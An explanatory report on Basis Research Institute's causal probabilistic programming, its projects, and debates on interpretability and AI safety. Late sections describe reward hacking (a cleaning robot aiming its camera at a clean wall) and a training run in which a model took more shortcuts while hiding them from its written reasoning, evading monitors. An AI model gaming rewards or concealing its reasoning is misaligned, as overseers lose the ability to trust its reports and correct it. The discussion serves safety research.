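# Basis Research Institute on AI's benefits, its risks and reasoning that people can inspect

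## What is Basis, and what good does it say its kind of AI would do?

Basis Research Institute is a nonprofit artificial-intelligence research organisation in New York, with 501(c)(3) status, the US tax category for public charities. Zenna Tavares, Eli Bingham and Emily Mackevicius founded it and direct it; Mackevicius's *Curriculum Vitae* lists her as co-founder from 2022. Basis's first goal is to understand and build intelligence, which means working out the mathematics of reasoning, learning, deciding and explaining, and writing software that uses it. Its second is to "advance society's ability to solve intractable problems". Work on hard problems is meant to expose gaps in the theory, and better theory is meant to make the next problem easier.

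Tavares has a doctorate in cognitive science and statistics from MIT and studies how people learn about the world by observing it and acting on it. Bingham is a machine-learning researcher who used to work at Uber AI Labs. Mackevicius is a neuroscientist who studied how birds learn to sing. They work with about thirty people, including part-timers, students and operations staff. Many of the thirty are programming-language specialists. The advisers include the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum and the computer scientist Armando Solar-Lezama, both of MIT.

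Before they founded Basis, Bingham co-created Pyro and Tavares designed Omega. Pyro is a programming language for reasoning under uncertainty that runs on deep-learning tools and has many users in universities and industry. Omega is a smaller language for answering what-if questions. Basis has since extended Pyro with ChiRho, which lets users ask questions about cause and effect.

### Programs, causes and what-ifs

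A probabilistic program is code that describes how data could have arisen, including the role of chance. A computer can run it backwards to infer causes from observations. *Typed Abstractions for Causal Probabilistic Programming* (Wang, Stein, Bingham and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a car that starts only if it has both fuel, with probability 0.8, and a working battery, with probability 0.9. Run forwards, the program gives a 72% chance that the car starts on a given morning (0.8 × 0.9). If the car doesn't start, running the program backwards gives a 71% chance that the tank was empty (0.2 divided by 0.28).

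The same few lines are a causal model, meaning a description of which quantities determine which others, precise enough to predict the effect of changing one. Fuel helps determine whether the car starts, but starting the car by rolling it downhill doesn't put fuel in the tank.

An intervention sets a variable by outside action, written do(X = x), rather than just observing its value. Filling the tank is do(fuel = true), and it raises the chance of a start to 90%. In this small model, seeing a full tank would give the same 90%. Observing and intervening give different results when a hidden factor influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect, as in the sample code in Basis's *Causal Reasoning with ChiRho*. There, a hidden quantity h averages 0, x is h plus noise, and y is x plus h plus more noise. Someone who observes x = 1 should guess that h is above average, at about 0.5, and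 so expect y to be 1.5. Someone who sets x to 1 doesn't change h, so they should expect y to be 1. A policymaker who used 1.5 to predict the result of setting x to 1 would overstate the effect by half.

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. For example, if the car failed to start this morning, would it have started with fuel in the tank? The probability is lower than 90%, because the failure is some evidence of a flat battery. Wang and colleagues write a program with two copies of the morning. The battery is the same in both, but only the second copy is sure to have fuel. The program keeps the cases in which the first car fails, which have a total probability of 0.28, and checks how often the second car starts. The battery works in 0.18 of that 0.28, so the answer is about 64%. ChiRho automates this kind of rewriting,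 which soon becomes impractical to do by hand for larger models.

Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that explains given examples or meets a given specification. Given only the example "2 becomes 4", a synthesiser might return a program that doubles or one that squares. Adding the example "3 becomes 9" rules out doubling. A world model is an internal model of how an environment works, such as a program that reproduces the rules of a video game. It can be used to predict, plan and answer what-if questions. A neurosymbolic system combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs. For example, a network might pick out the objects in a camera image, and a hand-written program might then calculate which will collide.

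### The founding document

Basis's team wrote its founding document in 2022 and published it in May 2025. The Chinese writer 范阳 (2025) reposted it in *Basis*, with a translation and much of the English text. The team starts from the belief, which it traces to Leibniz, that human intelligence separates into general reasoning machinery, which is the same for every problem, and the knowledge about particular problems that this machinery works on. If that is right, complicated problems do not need complicated technology. Basis holds that a few fundamental principles "confer an ability to solve problems in general".

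Such principles are hard to find and also hard to keep, because researchers who solve one applied problem often learn nothing about the next. The team looks to microprocessors, optimising compilers and relational databases, fields whose researchers stored what they learned in software that others could build on. A hospital, for example, can search its records without inventing its own way to search. Basis wants to build software like this for reasoning. Its researchers plan to write the principles they have into software, use that incomplete software on a scientific or social problem that existing tools cannot handle, add what they learn to the software, and repeat the process.

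The process would end in what the founders call a universal reasoning engine. A group of any size could use it to safely apply "the sum total of global knowledge" to its decisions. In a 2022 talk, *Blueprints for a Universal Reasoning Machine*, Tavares said that such an engine should be able to "express all forms of knowledge and automate all forms of inference".

The thesis relies heavily on the comparison with databases, perhaps too heavily. The designers of relational databases could say exactly what a correct answer to a query was before they made the answers fast. Nobody has a specification like that for reasoning in general, and the team concedes in the founding document that merging the relevant fields into one theory is a "seemingly insurmountable technical challenge", partly because each field has its own jargon and its own hand-made algorithms. The thesis is therefore unproven,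 and evidence for it would be code written for one problem that also helps substantially with another.

There is some evidence that the software is used. Basis's *Collaborative Animal Behavior Modeling with Collab* describes a package, built on Pyro and ChiRho, for studying animals that forage in groups. The evidence from outside the institute is more modest. Basis (2022) opened ChiRho's public code repository in September of that year, and by May 2025 it had 203 stars, the bookmarks that programmers leave on projects they like, and 12 forks, or independent copies. Stars are a crude measure of use, but 203 is a small number for software that Basis describes as a future "lingua franca of artificial intelligence".

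In 2022 the founders complained that the machine-learning systems of the time struggled with uncertainty, causality, generality, robustness and telling fact from fiction, and that even the most advanced fell far short of human breadth. By January 2026 Basis was putting the matter differently. In *Basis*, a talk to a workshop on programming languages, Gopinathan (2026), one of its research scientists, granted that machine learning was powerful and advancing rapidly, but objected that its techniques are "often ad-hoc, opaque and hard to analyse". Higher test scores do not resolve this second complaint, because it is about how much people can find out about a system.

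Both versions are compatible with deep learning. The car model has two yes-or-no variables, whether there is fuel and whether the battery works, so there are four cases to check. A model with thirty such variables has more than a billion cases, and exact calculation soon becomes impractical as more are added. The founders therefore plan to make "extensive use of learned components" to approximate the answers, while keeping the model's assumptions written out in an explicit program. They also want the system to treat computing time as scarce, so that deciding how long to work on a question becomes part of the reasoning. They call this approach causal computational rationality.

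### Five projects and their results by 2026

The founders wanted to work on applied problems that would force them to make general advances, and they criticised laboratories that treat applications as showcases. Five projects account for most of the promised benefit to society, and they are at very different stages.

The first is a model of a city that its residents can question. In Basis's *Citymaking through participatory modeling*, a resident might ask how likely a proposed policy is to affect them, which is a question about an intervention. A community group might ask how it would have fared under a different policy in the past, which is a counterfactual question. Basis suggested starting in particular neighbourhoods of New York, with rezoning meetings, street life or participatory budgeting, where residents help decide how to spend public money.

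Basis built a web tool named polis with the US Department of Commerce for a 2023 programme, The Opportunity Project. Local policymakers can use polis to look up data, find places similar to their own and explore what might follow from a change in policy. Basis tells users that polis is still in beta testing and that they should take all its predictions "with a grain of salt". It also labels the guide to the tool's causal part as work in progress. Polis is existing software for officials, while Basis describes the New York model for residents as a proposal. There is no published case of either tool changing a decision.

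In biology, the best instruments for reading a cell's state usually destroy the cell, so a biologist cannot measure the same cell before and after it turns malignant. In Basis's *Making impossible measurements of cell and tissue dynamics*, Bingham and Martin Jankowiak propose learning a model of how cells change over time from several incomplete sources: known mechanisms, reference datasets, and experiments that disturb cells on purpose. The model would "partially identify" the missing second measurement, a statistical term for narrowing down the possible answers without settling on one.

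That modesty is sensible, because many histories can fit the same snapshots. But the project is little more than a plan, and no paper or software from it appears to be public. ChiRho comes with tutorials on estimating how drugs affect gene expression in single cells and on systems that change continuously, and both would be useful for the project.

Mackevicius's group, which studies collective behaviour in animals, has produced the most results. In *Linking cognitive strategy, neural mechanism, and movement statistics in group foraging behaviors* (2024), Urbaniak, Xie and Mackevicius mathematically connected three disciplines' descriptions of the same behaviour. A cognitive scientist says that a bird values food, a neuroscientist that its brain computes a predictive map of where food is, and a statistician that food is a good predictor of where the bird will go next. Within their framework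 the three statements are equivalent, so a researcher can fit a statistical model to recorded movements and infer something about the animal's preferences. They tested the method on simulated animals and on an existing locust dataset, where it reproduced an earlier finding that locusts take account of what other locusts are doing. They also recorded birds in parks and used the method to compare how close different birds like to be to one another. The code is open.

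Reproducing a known result is a fair first check on a method. Inferring a bird's preferences from its movement is still only as reliable as the model in which the equivalence holds, and the bird may stay near its neighbours for reasons the model leaves out.

The group also studies rats. The Transmitter's *Hitting city streets to record rat behaviors* describes how the team recorded them in the Union Square subway station, in a wooded part of Central Park and on a Harlem street corner, using thermal cameras to follow them in the dark and ultrasonic recorders to pick up their calls. The team found that wild rats vocalise differently from laboratory rats. The fieldwork led to a 2025 preprint, *Computational Urban Ecology of New York City Rats*, and a conference abstract by Peterson, Batenkov and colleagues, *Toward Multimodal Models of Animal Communication*. Basis's *collab-environment* includes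 software for reconstructing and simulating behaviour in three dimensions. Basis had promised tools that would help policymakers and the public as well as scientists, but so far the results are for scientists.

Automated discovery is the project closest to the founding thesis and has the most ambitious promises. In *Autumn* (2023), Basis imagined machines that would find new laws of physics, or climate models that include economic and social systems. The post itself reports on AutumnSynth, an algorithm by Ria Das, Tenenbaum, Solar-Lezama and Tavares that generates source code for a simple grid-based video game from a recording of someone playing it.

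AutumnSynth first tries to explain every change on the screen by something visible or by the player's input. For example, Mario moves left when the player presses the left arrow, and a coin vanishes when Mario touches it. Some events cannot be explained this way. Mario can shoot only if he holds a coin, but the screen does not show how many he has, so the same key press sometimes fires a bullet and sometimes does nothing. The algorithm then adds a hidden variable, in effect a coin counter, and looks for rules for updating it that would explain these events.

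Within a 24-hour limit, AutumnSynth produced working models for 27 of the 30 games in the team's own collection. It also did so for 21 of the 27 games in a second set, which other researchers had designed. This is a strong result for program synthesis, because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. But it is still far from physics, because AutumnSynth recovered rules that a programmer had already written for small, tidy worlds, and it learned them from a human's play without choosing any experiments itself.

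The successor, Project MARA (Modeling, Abstraction and Reasoning Agents), focuses on choosing experiments, and Basis was still recruiting a postdoctoral researcher for it in 2026. That year the machine-learning conference ICML accepted a paper by Warrier, a research trainee on the project, and colleagues on testing such agents with a benchmark named AutumnBench. Basis's larger ambition, still a plan, is a system that discovers models of the same thing at different levels and passes information between them. The standard example in Basis's *Emulating intuitive scientific discovery* is a light switch, which a person can think of as a cause of light, as a circuit or as a solid object to push, moving between these views as the task requires.

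The last project, the Rational Automated Design Agent (R-ADA), is a machine that designs robots. It is the clearest example of a neurosymbolic system among the five. A large language model would operate the design software that engineers use and break the job into steps, while probabilistic programs would track uncertainty and correct for differences between simulated and real robots. The designs are meant to take account of how easy a robot is to manufacture and maintain. The founders say existing automated methods either need enormous computing power or can only adjust a few continuous measurements, such as the length of a limb, so they rarely produce a new shape.

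The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, supports R-ADA through its £94 million *Robot Dexterity* programme. Tavares's team is one of 26 selected to develop new hardware. ARIA lists the project as active and gives no results. No robot design or paper from the project seems to be public yet.

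## Why would an explicit causal model be easier to inspect and trust?

The founders' case for trusting this kind of AI starts with how it represents knowledge. In the founding document, which 范阳 reposted, they call it a central conviction that knowledge can be represented as programs and reasoning as "transformations of those programs". They want machines that "introspect on their own reasoning to explain how and why" they reach a conclusion. Basis was more cautious about readability in its 2023 post on AutumnSynth, where it called programs "often interpretable".

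At the January 2026 workshop, Gopinathan complained about opaque machine learning and suggested remedies from programming-language research, including program synthesis, probabilistic programming and algebraic effects, a way of changing what a program's instructions do without rewriting the program. She specialises in formal verification, in which a computer constructs a proof that a piece of software is correct. People in that field expect to check software line by line, and ChiRho shows how far that approach can be applied to questions of cause and effect.

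### How ChiRho changes a program

A ChiRho user starts with an ordinary Pyro program in which every random choice has a name. To ask about an intervention, the user gives ChiRho the program and a new value for one of the named choices. ChiRho returns a second program in which the new value replaces the original line's result, and every later line uses it. The other lines stay the same. Basis' tutorial *Causal probabilistic programming without tears* calls the underlying assumption "autonomy", meaning that an intervention changes a few parts of a mechanism and leaves the rest alone.

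For a counterfactual, ChiRho builds a two-copy program like the one for the car, duplicating only what lies downstream of the intervention. The result is again an ordinary Pyro program, so Pyro's standard methods can compute the answer. The developers write in Basis' *Design Notes* that they wanted to keep models, queries and inference separate. A doctor can write the model, an administrator can run ten different queries on it, and an engineer can replace the algorithm that computes the answers, without changing one another's work.

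### A treatment that looks harmful

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severe cases, and doctors give a treatment to 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. The program below describes how these patients fare. In it, flip(0.5) is randomly true half the time.

```
severe  = flip(0.5)
treated = flip(0.8) if severe else flip(0.2)
if severe:
    recovers = flip(0.5) if treated else flip(0.3)
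else:
    recovers = flip(0.9) if treated else flip(0.8)
```

In the records that this program generates, four in five treated patients are severely ill, compared with one in five untreated patients. As a result, 58% of treated patients recover (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58), against 70% of untreated ones (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.70), and the treatment seems to lower the recovery rate by 12 percentage points.

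The intervention do(treated = true) overrides the second line. Severity then no longer affects who gets treated, so half of the treated patients are severe cases, and 70% of them recover (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9). Under do(treated = false), 55% recover, so the treatment raises the recovery rate by 15 percentage points. Basis's tutorial has an example with the same structure, in which stress leads people to smoke and also causes cancer. In that example, smokers get cancer 47 percentage points more often than non-smokers, but forcing people to smoke raises the cancer rate by only 5 points.

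A reader can check most of the hospital program. Admission records would confirm or refute the first line. Doctors could say whether they choose patients by severity, as in the second line, and a clinical trial could test the recovery rates. The reader can also dispute the unstated assumption that nothing besides severity influences both treatment and recovery. If richer patients got the treatment more often and recovered better even without it, the 15-point estimate would be too high.

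Now delete severity:

```
treated  = flip(0.5)
recovers = flip(0.58) if treated else flip(0.7)
```

This program is shorter and easier to read, and it reproduces the hospital's records of treatment and recovery exactly, but its answer is the opposite of the correct one.

| | Recovery if treated | Recovery if untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Records, under either program | 58% | 70% |
| Intervention, program with severity | 70% | 55% |
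| Intervention, program without severity | 58% | 70% |

The comparison separates four properties that people tend to confuse when they call a system explainable. A program is readable if a person can follow it. It is true of the world if its lines, and its omissions, match what happens to patients. The computation is correct if the number the computer reports follows from the program. The program is used if the decision really came from it. The short program is false, even though it is readable, the computer can run it without error, and a hospital might well act on it.

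Being able to read a program still helps people judge whether it is true, because someone who knows hospitals can notice that severity is missing. Tests of predictive accuracy can't reveal the omission here, since both programs fit the records equally well. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that if trust only meant confidence in a model's performance, an accurate enough model would be trustworthy and interpretability would serve no purpose. But an accurate model can mislead people who use it for something other than what it learned to do. Lipton cites a model of pneumonia deaths that rated patients with asthma as lower-risk. They did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive.

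### What ChiRho leaves to its users

ChiRho offers some help with doubtful assumptions. Users who are unsure which variables cause which can write several candidate programs and give each a probability. The tutorial does this with one program in which smoking causes cancer and another in which cancer causes smoking. The estimated effect of smoking on cancer then has a sharp peak at zero, because smoking has no effect on cancer in the second program.

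A hospital could give the long and short programs even odds in the same way. The odds would stay even however many records of treatment and recovery it then collected, because both programs predict those records equally well. Recording severity would show which program is right, since severe patients who get the treatment recover 50% of the time, not 58%. ChiRho won't alert users to this because it has no automated check of identifiability, meaning whether the available data could determine the answer. Basis also states that ChiRho offers no support for judging whether causal assumptions are valid. *Typed Abstractions for Causal Probabilistic Programming*, which two Basis researchers co-wrote, likewise leaves identifiability to be addressed separately. Basis is open about these limits, but users still have to judge identifiability and the causal assumptions themselves, which is the hardest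 part of the job.

Counterfactuals depend on a further assumption about whether a patient's luck stays the same when the treatment changes. For an untreated patient who did not recover, the chance that treatment would have led to recovery is 71% if the program draws the patient's luck afresh for the treated case. If luck is instead a single number between 0 and 1, the same in both cases, and the patient recovers when it falls below the relevant recovery rate, the chance is 40%. Both assumptions fit every figure in the table, and even a randomised trial couldn't show which is right, because nobody ever sees the same patient both treated and untreated.

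In classical theory, the two worlds share the same luck. But Basis warns in the *Design Notes* that a model may by default draw it separately for each world, and that users may have to rewrite the random step to prevent this. So a reader could follow every line of the hospital program and still not know whether the system would answer 71% or 40%. The advantage of having a program is that a careful programmer can write the assumption out, but only if they know about it.

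### Rudin's case for models that need no explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has made the best-known argument for systems that are inspectable by design, meaning that people can read their working parts. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects to the common practice of training an opaque model and then fitting a second, simpler model to explain it. The second model can't match the first everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the first. If the two agree 90% of the time, the second misdescribes the first in the other 10% of cases, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

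An explanation can mislead even when it closely matches a model's outputs. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted its own model to COMPAS's scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model can imitate the scores by using race even if COMPAS does not. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its explanation is the computation that produces its predictions.

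COMPAS takes no account of the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. If the model were transparent, they could see the omission, just as a doctor could spot the missing severity line.

Rudin argues that models can be readable without predicting less well, contrary to the usual objection. Her evidence includes a three-rule model, based only on age and number of past crimes, that predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses 130 or more inputs. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. But being able to read the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly.

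Rudin lists causality and generative structure among the constraints that can make a model interpretable, so Basis's programs fit her proposal. But her examples support only part of Basis's case. They mostly concern tables whose columns already have a clear meaning, and she grants that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision. The three-rule model also isn't causal. It predicts who will be arrested again, so a judge who wanted to know how detention would change a defendant's chance of rearrest would need a different model.

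### Size and labels

Lipton distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether someone can prove that it will settle on a single solution. The hospital program does well on the first two, because a reader with some patience can work out every answer by hand and each of its seven numbers has a plain meaning.

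It does well largely because it is small. Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are inherently interpretable, and suggests that a large enough one could be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable models, still uses Lipton's three categories and keeps its decision trees simulatable by limiting their depth.

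Causal programs grow quickly too. The hospital program needs four recovery rates, one for each combination of severity and treatment. If it used ten yes-or-no facts about each patient instead of severity alone, a full table would need 2,048 rates. A modeller can replace the table with a formula, which adds an assumption, or with a neural network, which is harder to read. Basis' *Our work* describes technology for environments of "boundless complexity", so the institute can't rely on its models staying small.

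Even a small causal model may be less clear than it looks. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, the alignment researcher Wentworth (2022) argues that a causal diagram is understandable mostly because of its labels. Wentworth's example is a textbook model in which the season affects rain and sprinklers, both of which wet the pavement. The mathematics would be identical if the variables had random strings for names, or if they described someone's sleep. Wentworth sees interpretability as connecting a model's internal quantities to things in the world, and argues that nobody can do that better for an unlabelled node in a causal model than for a neuron in a network.

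The argument is strong against anyone who treats a variable's label as evidence of what it measures. If the hospital's "severe" column actually recorded who arrived by ambulance, the program would be just as easy to read but would give the wrong advice. However, people who build a model from measured data can find out how the hospital filled in the column. The argument is stronger for variables that a machine invents, such as AutumnSynth's coin counter, which has no meaningful name. A person can still work out what it counts from the rules that update and use it, at least in a world that small.

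A later reviewer of Wentworth's post thought the point important but the title too strong. The reviewer argued that a probabilistic program with 5 unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to interpret than a neural network that needs 5,000 to solve the same problem, but that neither is usefully interpretable if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion. The reviewer expects a program with general intelligence to be too large to interpret, with billions of unlabelled nodes that a machine inferred from data. Size seems the right way to frame the disagreement. Basis's published models are fairly small, but the systems it hopes to build would be close to the sizes that worry the reviewer.

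### Can a very large model stay readable?

*Research Agenda* (2025), by a researcher outside Basis, argues that people could understand a powerful world model written in a symbolic language. The aim is to have such a model, with no agent attached, for solving problems in AI safety. Reading it would be hard, like getting to know a "vast complex codebase" while learning new physics from a textbook, but people do both.

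The researcher disputes the objection that advanced world models are inherently messy, arguing that human minds already contain a counterexample. People have small working memories, yet they understand economies and living bodies by breaking them into parts, understanding each part, and then understanding the whole in terms of the parts. Each step is simple given the steps before it. A machine might find such a structure by searching for the shortest description of a large body of data, written in a language that people can read, such as Python. An opaque network would make a poor description because each of its parameters would add to the length.

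The agenda also addresses the poor record of symbolic AI, which it attributes to the difficulty of searching for a good program by moving from one program to another. On its account, a learning process could take any route, including through neural networks, as long as it ended with a symbolic model. This fits Basis's plans, which give learned components a large role.

The argument is weakest where it appeals to human minds. Lipton observes that people have none of the three kinds of transparency, and the researcher concedes in a footnote that parts of a human world model may be accessible only to intuition. Being able to use a concept also doesn't mean being able to write it down for somebody else. Of the agenda's three subproblems, the researcher considers the theory well developed for one, has not yet formalised the second, and has only preliminary ideas about the third. The agenda gives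 a reason to think a large readable model could exist, but nobody has built one.

### Neural networks inside the program

Opaque parts are already common in the software that Basis uses. Bingham, Chen and colleagues (2018) built their language, *Pyro*, on the deep-learning toolkit PyTorch. To handle large datasets, they used stochastic variational inference, which adjusts a probability distribution from a simple family until it is as close as possible to the right answer. Neural networks can be part of the model or part of the inference in such a system, and they cause different problems in each.

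In the hospital program, a network might replace the recovery rates and predict recovery from severity, treatment and a scan. A reader could still see which facts recovery depends on, and do(treated = true) would still work, but how the network uses the scan would be hidden in its weights. It might have learned to recognise the scanner in the intensive-care ward. Finding that out would require mechanistic interpretability, which studies a trained network's internal activity to try to work out what it computes.

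A network that helps with inference leaves the model readable but may give the wrong number. Some approximation is unavoidable in large models. Basis writes in the *Design Notes* that exact counterfactual answers require a kind of conditioning that is intractable in general, and suggests accepting simulated cases that come close to the observed facts without matching them exactly. The tutorial's method instead simplifies by treating the unknown probabilities as independent of one another. This does little harm if the hospital has recorded severity. If it hasn't, the unknown probabilities depend on one another, and the method can be overconfident.

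The best defense of Basis's approach is that people can check its parts separately. Radiologists can test the network that reads scans. An engineer can test the inference on small models, where exact answers are available, or on invented data with a known answer, as Basis does in its tutorial. If the system gave 62% for do(treated = true) when the program implies 70%, the engineer would know that the error was in the computation, not in the medical assumptions. A single network trained end to end doesn't have separate parts that can be tested this way.

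Two things weaken this reply. First, interventions can produce combinations that are rare in the data. If doctors had treated only one mild patient in a thousand, a recovery network could pass every ordinary test and still be unreliable for treated mild patients, who make up half of the population under do(treated = true). Second, if engineers train the parts together, a part may no longer match its label. If training rewards a severity network for improving predictions of recovery, its "severe" output may begin to carry other information that helps predict recovery. Training each part on its own prevents this, but probably reduces performance somewhat.

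Checking the parts also does not establish that the program made the decision. In a system like the planned robot designer, R-ADA, a language model would work alongside probabilistic programs and could recommend something other than a program's answer. Similar doubts apply to the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. With an explicit program, an auditor could at least test directly whether it made the decision. The auditor could swap the hospital program for the short version without severity, which reverses the advice, and see whether the system's recommendation reverses too. If it doesn't, something other than the program determined the recommendation.

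## What do Basis and its researchers say about AI risk?

Basis as an institute has published very little about AI risk. In the founding document that 范阳 reposted, the founders hope that any group will be able to use their reasoning engine "safely", but they don't explain what would make it safe. They add that such software could help with some of the gravest problems in science and society if people develop it carefully. One of the five values they want to hire and plan by is "Deliberative", by which they mean constantly asking what Basis is trying to do, why, and how its actions could affect individuals and society.

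That value is hard to find in the founders' five criteria for choosing projects. One criterion is risk, but it means risk to Basis, such as relying on a single theoretical breakthrough. None of the five covers whether someone could misuse the result.

Basis is clearer about openness, and promises to release the core of its platform under a permissive open-source licence. The founders argue that this will give more people access to the technology, and that some of them will extend and deploy it "in ways we could not have imagined". They mean this as a benefit, though someone worried about misuse could use the same words as a warning. They also have practical reasons, including a clean legal basis for working with outsiders and better feedback than papers alone provide.

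Basis does not appear to have published a position on losing control of AI, misuse, pausing development or regulation. On its mission page, it promises an organisation that "puts human values first" but mentions none of these subjects. Their absence doesn't show what Basis thinks about them.

### The roadmap that four Basis scientists signed

Basis's three directors and Karen Schroeder, its research operations manager, co-wrote a much fuller statement with eleven other people. It is a long roadmap on how the study of brains and minds could make AI safer, first released in November 2024 and revised in April 2025. The roadmap isn't Basis policy, but the four from Basis are among the six contributors named in its chapter on cognitive architectures.

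Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, start with existing problems, including biased systems, mass surveillance and AI's effect on the climate. They then list misuse by malicious people, accidents caused by badly specified objectives, catastrophes caused by autonomous systems, and races between companies that lead to the release of unsafe agents. They are most concerned about future agents that can act on their own across many fields. Such agents could be very valuable, but people might lose control of them.

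The authors sort safety work under three headings from a 2018 DeepMind framework. Robustness means coping with unexpected inputs, and includes recognising gaps in the system's knowledge. Specification means getting a system to "do what we mean, not what we say". Assurance means checking that a system works as intended, for example by interpreting its inner workings or monitoring it in use.

The paper proposes that safe AI copy only selected human traits, such as robust perception and the ability to cooperate. It acknowledges that people may seem an odd model, since they fight wars and are prone to prejudice.

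### From human behaviour to readable programs

The chapter argues that AI developers mostly test models and keep whichever scores best, so their ability to build systems is growing faster than their ability to predict how those systems will fail. It proposes developing cognitive architectures, which are formal theories of how a mind represents the world, updates its beliefs, reasons and acts. Software based on such a theory would consist of separate modules with clear interfaces, and engineers could verify each module independently.

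The contributors hope safety will come largely from inductive biases, the built-in assumptions that let people learn from little data. A child assumes, for instance, that a ball still exists after it rolls behind a sofa. The contributors expect human-like assumptions to steer an AI system towards reasonable interpretations and to give it sensible defaults when it is uncertain. But researchers have managed to write such assumptions down only in small demonstrations, so the contributors want machines to learn them from human behaviour.

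The researchers would begin by collecting data on tasks that people do much better than AI systems when both use the same interface. A large gap suggests that people have a useful bias the AI lacks. The researchers would record people at many such tasks, ideally with their eye movements and brain activity, and change the conditions partway through to see how they cope. A standard machine-learning model could then learn the biases by fitting these records. This would make specification easier, because nobody would have to define sensible behaviour in a formula.

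One of the chapter's examples is ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on coloured grids, which language models at the time solved much less well than people. Later models have come much closer to human scores. As gaps like this close, researchers can no longer use them to decide where to look. Another difficulty is that, although the roadmap promises to copy human behaviour selectively, a model trained on records of human choices will learn both caution and prejudice unless someone filters the data.

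The contributors also want a programming language that can describe both minds and tasks. A program for a mind relates an agent's observations to its beliefs, while a program for a task relates its sensors and actions to the outside world. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a reward whenever its camera shows a clean floor. In the task program, the image depends on the floor and the camera's direction, and the reward depends only on the image. A reader can see that the robot could earn its reward by pointing the camera at a clean wall. AI researchers call this reward hacking. The contributors want the language to include the causal diagrams that others have used to analyse it.

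Large neural networks could serve as components of these programs. Assurance would improve because the boundaries between components would be natural places for monitoring and safety constraints. ChiRho already provides part of such a language, for questions about interventions and counterfactuals.

Finally, the contributors would train three large models on the behavioural data. The behaviour model would predict what a person, an animal or an AI system will do in a given task. The cognition model would generate a probabilistic program that explains the behaviour. The inference model would estimate that program's answers without using too much computing power. If the task were to find out why a car won't start, the behaviour model might predict that most drivers check the fuel gauge first. The cognition model might generate a program that includes the fuel and the battery, and the inference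 model would estimate the 71% chance of an empty tank.

The approach is meant to improve robustness. Researchers could see where simulated people and an AI system respond differently to unusual inputs. A system that builds new programs from old knowledge should also cope better with situations outside its training. The readable program helps less if researchers use it only to explain another AI system, because Rudin's objection to such second models then applies.

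The contributors admit that behavioural and especially neural data are expensive and slow to collect, that training would need substantial computing power, and that the language would be as hard to develop as PyTorch. They still think the whole system is achievable with today's technology, partly because these risks are mostly independent. But independence helps little when the plan needs every part to work. If three independent parts each had a 70% chance of success, all three would succeed only 34% of the time. Some parts, especially the language, would still be useful alone.

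### Other ways to check an AI system

The chapter's approach requires developers to build a new kind of system, while mechanistic interpretability has the great advantage of starting from the networks they already have. Mineault and colleagues don't treat the two as competing approaches, and they separately propose using neuroscience methods to study trained networks.

The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that this kind of research can provide enough certainty. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak (2025) suspects that the algorithms inside AI systems are inherently messy, so any description simple enough to understand will sometimes be wrong. For safety, he would rather have a description that holds in 99.999% of cases than one people can follow. He still thinks interpretability can help with diagnosis, for example by showing which of two training methods produces more deception.

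A system that runs on a readable program avoids part of this problem, because the program describes exactly what the system computes. But if accurate concepts are messy, the program will be long and hard to follow. Barak also doubts that safety methods with no sign of working on current models will work on future ones. He expects future models to be largely scaled-up versions of today's, while the NeuroAI contributors are betting on a different kind of system.

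Developers can also read the reasoning a language model writes before it answers. This takes few resources and works on existing systems, and Barak thinks it may be much more robust than interpreting a network's internal activity. However, training can change what a model writes without improving its behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning.

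Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the model did take 26% more shortcuts, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

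Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use this to illustrate why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Reading the reasoning would still have revealed nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts at the end of the run. But even without such a penalty, a model that can control what it writes might be able to hide its reasons. Cheng reports that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has more of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test for it didn't yet exist.

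An explicit program that produces the answer can't diverge from the computation in this way, but the written reasoning of a language model working alongside it, as in R-ADA, still could.

A more demanding approach requires mathematical proof that an AI system meets a safety specification. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, explains on its page *Yoshua Bengio* that this takes a world model, the specification and a verifier that produces the proof. ARIA, which funds R-ADA, has a separate programme, Safeguarded AI, with the same basic design. The programme's thesis is that a "gatekeeper" could use such proofs to decide what another AI system may do.

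This is probably the approach closest to Basis's, because a verifier needs a world model that can be analyzed mathematically, and a causal program is a natural candidate. But if the model is wrong, what the verifier proves may not hold in the real world. Suppose the specification requires at least 60% of a hospital's patients to recover. A verifier using the short program that leaves out severity could prove that treating nobody meets this standard, because the program gives a 70% recovery rate. If the full program is right, only 55% would recover.

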